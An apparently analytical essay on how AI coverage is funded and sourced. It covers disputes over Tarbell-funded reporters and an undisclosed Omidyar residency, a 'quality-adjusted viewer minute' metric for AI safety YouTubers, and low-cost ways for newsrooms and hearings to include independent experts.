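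Industry groups can hire creators as well. If one paid a popular maths channel to explain why regulating AI would help China, that would be an advocacy grant, and the video should carry the same disclosure as a video paid for by the Future of Life Institute. The creator should say who paid before the argument begins, since few viewers read the description underneath. The creator should also say who funds the group, because a group with a made-up name like "Citizens for Responsible Innovation" could be a front for a chip manufacturer or for a safety charity.

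### Complaints about the funders

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* counts about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Tarbell therefore shares METR's problem of having donors who invested in Anthropic, and it depends on far fewer donors than METR does.

In late 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News about an article on the company's legal threats against nonprofit critics. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI objected to the author's funding, not the reporting. The author was a fellow of Tarbell, which had received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the article. NBC quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, responded that OpenAI was trying to discredit the article without addressing its findings.

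The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of what Tarbell has received, so it is unlikely to have bought a story at NBC. But the article was partly about the institute, so NBC should have mentioned the connection from the start.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use. Most of these are present harms, so a donor who wanted more coverage of extinction risk would have got little of it. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may well have been writing similar stories. That comparison would be the obvious way to test whether the funding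 changes coverage.

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the very hostile newsletter Dossier, makes a better complaint. It argues that a funder doesn't need to edit anybody's copy if it can choose which reporters to pay. Tarbell's staff make the final decision when its judges disagree. The argument is correct, though it also applies to every other charity that funds journalism, and to every editor. If a newsroom with two technology reporters accepts a third, free of charge, who writes only about AI, its coverage of AI will rise even if nobody tells the new reporter what to think. The Examiner points out that NBC announced major layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. Coverage that a donor pays for may survive cuts that end other coverage.

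Tani covers the media for Semafor, which briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He credits Tarbell's fellows with scoops, including some that were positive about AI and some that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. This is decent evidence that Tarbell doesn't protect its donors' investments. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He asked a leading expert on media ethics about the arrangement, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

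A dispute in November 2026 concerned the writer Jasmine Sun's funding from Omidyar Network, which had bought Anthropic shares for $1.5 million in 2024. The shares were worth more than $55 million when trading began. 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site ZeroHedge, says that Sun had received $50,000 from an Omidyar residency earlier that year. On the day Anthropic set its share price, the New York Times published her article about what the company's employees believe, which did not mention the residency. Omidyar Network says its resident reporters have full editorial autonomy, and there is no direct evidence that it interfered. Tarbell had also supported Sun, but for an August story on data centres, which disclosed the grant.

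The Times could have dealt with the problem in one sentence. Readers might then have decided that a finished residency was no reason to doubt the article, which also asked whether Anthropic could keep to its mission after the share sale.

### What a viewer minute is worth

Most funders can say how many articles or videos they paid for, but not what these achieved. In 2025 Abramovitch and Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to do better for YouTube channels about AI safety. GiveWell is an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen's equivalent is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, which they calculate like this:

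views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the number of minutes people watched. The other three are judgements. *Qa* is how much the typical viewer matters compared with a random person, *Qf* is how well the video conveys something important, and *Qm*, which runs from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

Robert Miles has been making videos about AI safety for about ten years. The length of each video multiplied by its views adds up to about 96 million minutes. Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched 33% of each video, which leaves 31.6 million. They didn't know his costs, but he had apparently received about $300,000 over three years from one fund, so they assumed $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. That comes to 31.6 viewer minutes per dollar.

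They gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. He scored 1 on *Qf*, because his average video was their reference for it, and 1 for his message. The result is 31.6 × 12, or about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes if you pay people the world's average wage to watch.

Miles's videos therefore look about four times as good as YouTube advertising before the weights, and far better after them. The table shows what happens to his score when other people choose the weights:

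| Whose judgement | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Abramovitch and Chen's | 379 |
| Someone who gives his audience a weight of 4 | 126 |
| Someone who thinks his viewers matter as much as anyone else | 32 |
| Someone who half agrees with his message | 190 |
| Someone who wants people to hear the opposite | −379 |

There is little evidence for the weight of 12. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and they all mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. That is a real effect, but Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a regular social event, and he concedes that this biased the sample towards people interested in AI safety.

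Even the estimates of viewer minutes are uncertain. The creator of another channel, The Inside View, replied that his TikTok videos had produced 160 viewer minutes per dollar, not 18. The estimate of 18 was based on his number of views and a guess at how long people watched. He also thought it was much too high to assume that people watch 33% of a podcast, because they watched only about 12% of his most popular ones.

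In the version on Manifund's site, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen discloses that his organisation, which funds AI safety projects, had already supported such videos and was considering a fellowship for creators. Mox has since advertised a paid three-month fellowship for 20 people, on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes.

The bigger problem is that viewer minutes don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose two videos cost $10,000 each. The first reaches 100,000 people who already worry about AI, and they watch for ten minutes each. The second reaches 20,000 people who have never thought about the subject. They watch for five minutes each, and 2% of them change their minds. The first video gets 100 viewer minutes per dollar but changes nobody's mind, while the second gets only 10 but changes 400 minds at $25 each. The weights could correct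 for this only if the evaluator already knew which viewers were persuadable.

Completion rates and follows are a slightly better measure than view counts. The Inside View's most popular TikTok had 1.4 million views. About 15.5% of viewers watched to the end, and about 11,000 people followed the account, fewer than one for every 100 views. To learn whether videos change beliefs, a funder would have to run an experiment, for example by inviting a random half of a group to watch a series and asking everyone the same questions a month later.

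The measure also doesn't work for journalism, because any funder who used *Qm* to choose reporters would be paying for advocacy. If a reporter finds that a feared risk is much smaller than people think and explains this well to a million viewers, an evaluator who wants more alarm would give the story a negative score.

### Changes that cost very little

Newsrooms could do quite a lot without grants. Company executives dominate coverage partly because they are easy to reach, so a directory of outside experts would help if reporters could use it on deadline. Each entry should list the subjects the person has worked on, whether they have tested the models themselves, who funds them and how quickly they respond to calls. Britain's Science Media Centre already collects scientists' comments on breaking stories and sends them to reporters. Someone would have to keep an AI directory up to date, and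 whoever did so would have some power over who gets quoted.

Reporters could also ask everyone they interview about AI whether they own shares or options in an AI company, who pays their organisation, and whether a company gives them access that it could take away. Most answers would not be worth printing, but some would fit in a few words, such as "who still owns shares in OpenAI" after Jacob Coxon's name. The same rule should apply to people who think the danger is exaggerated, such as Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company.

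Independent comment on product launches is harder to get because outsiders haven't used the product yet. Companies often brief reporters in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. A newsroom could accept only if it may show the material to an independent expert who agrees to the same condition. If the company refuses, the reporter can say so in the article and note that the test results are the company's own. The newsroom could also wait a week and interview people who have used the model. It would lose some clicks, but the later article would probably be more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

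Hearings and summits need places for outsiders, but preparation matters more. An academic who first sees a company's safety report on the morning of a hearing can't say much about it. Legislators could require companies to submit their evidence a week early and share it with every witness. They could also pay for travel, which is a significant expense for a charity with four employees but not for OpenAI. And they could put outsiders on the same panel as the executives, so that each can answer the other while the press is still there.

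### Who chooses the outsiders?

These measures all require someone to decide which outsiders deserve an audience. Independence isn't enough, because a person with no ties to any company can still be wrong, and a larger audience would spread the mistake. It makes more sense to choose people for their expertise on the question being discussed. A hearing on whether a model helps hackers needs a security researcher, and a hearing on jobs needs an economist, but neither expert has special authority on whether AI could cause human extinction.

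Funders and editors also tend to choose people they already find sensible. They could limit this by publishing their criteria and putting someone who disagrees with them on the selection panel. Tarbell, for example, could give one seat to a journalist who thinks existential risk is overblown, and the Pulitzer Center could give one to a journalist who takes it seriously. They could also publish a rough breakdown of the pitches they reject, by their stance on AI risk. People could then ask why if, say, nine in ten sceptical pitches failed but only half of the alarmed ones did.

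Editors need to invite sceptics of existential risk on their merits, and inviting one doesn't cover the others, because their views differ. Yann LeCun doubts that catastrophe is likely, Cal Newport doubts superintelligence itself, and Sarah Shoker worries more about weapons already in use.

Surveys of AI researchers show that neither the more worried view of AI risk nor the less worried one is fringe. Journalists often invite one person from each side for balance, and here that is unlikely to make a fringe opinion look like half the field. The greater danger is that audiences hear only one view. If, say, 45% of researchers hold the more worried view, two picked at random will agree about half the time, but five will all agree only about 7% of the time. A programme that always interviews one or two experts should therefore vary them from week to week.

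Reporters have an even easier method. At the end of each interview, they can ask the source to name the best-informed person who disagrees with them, and then call that person.
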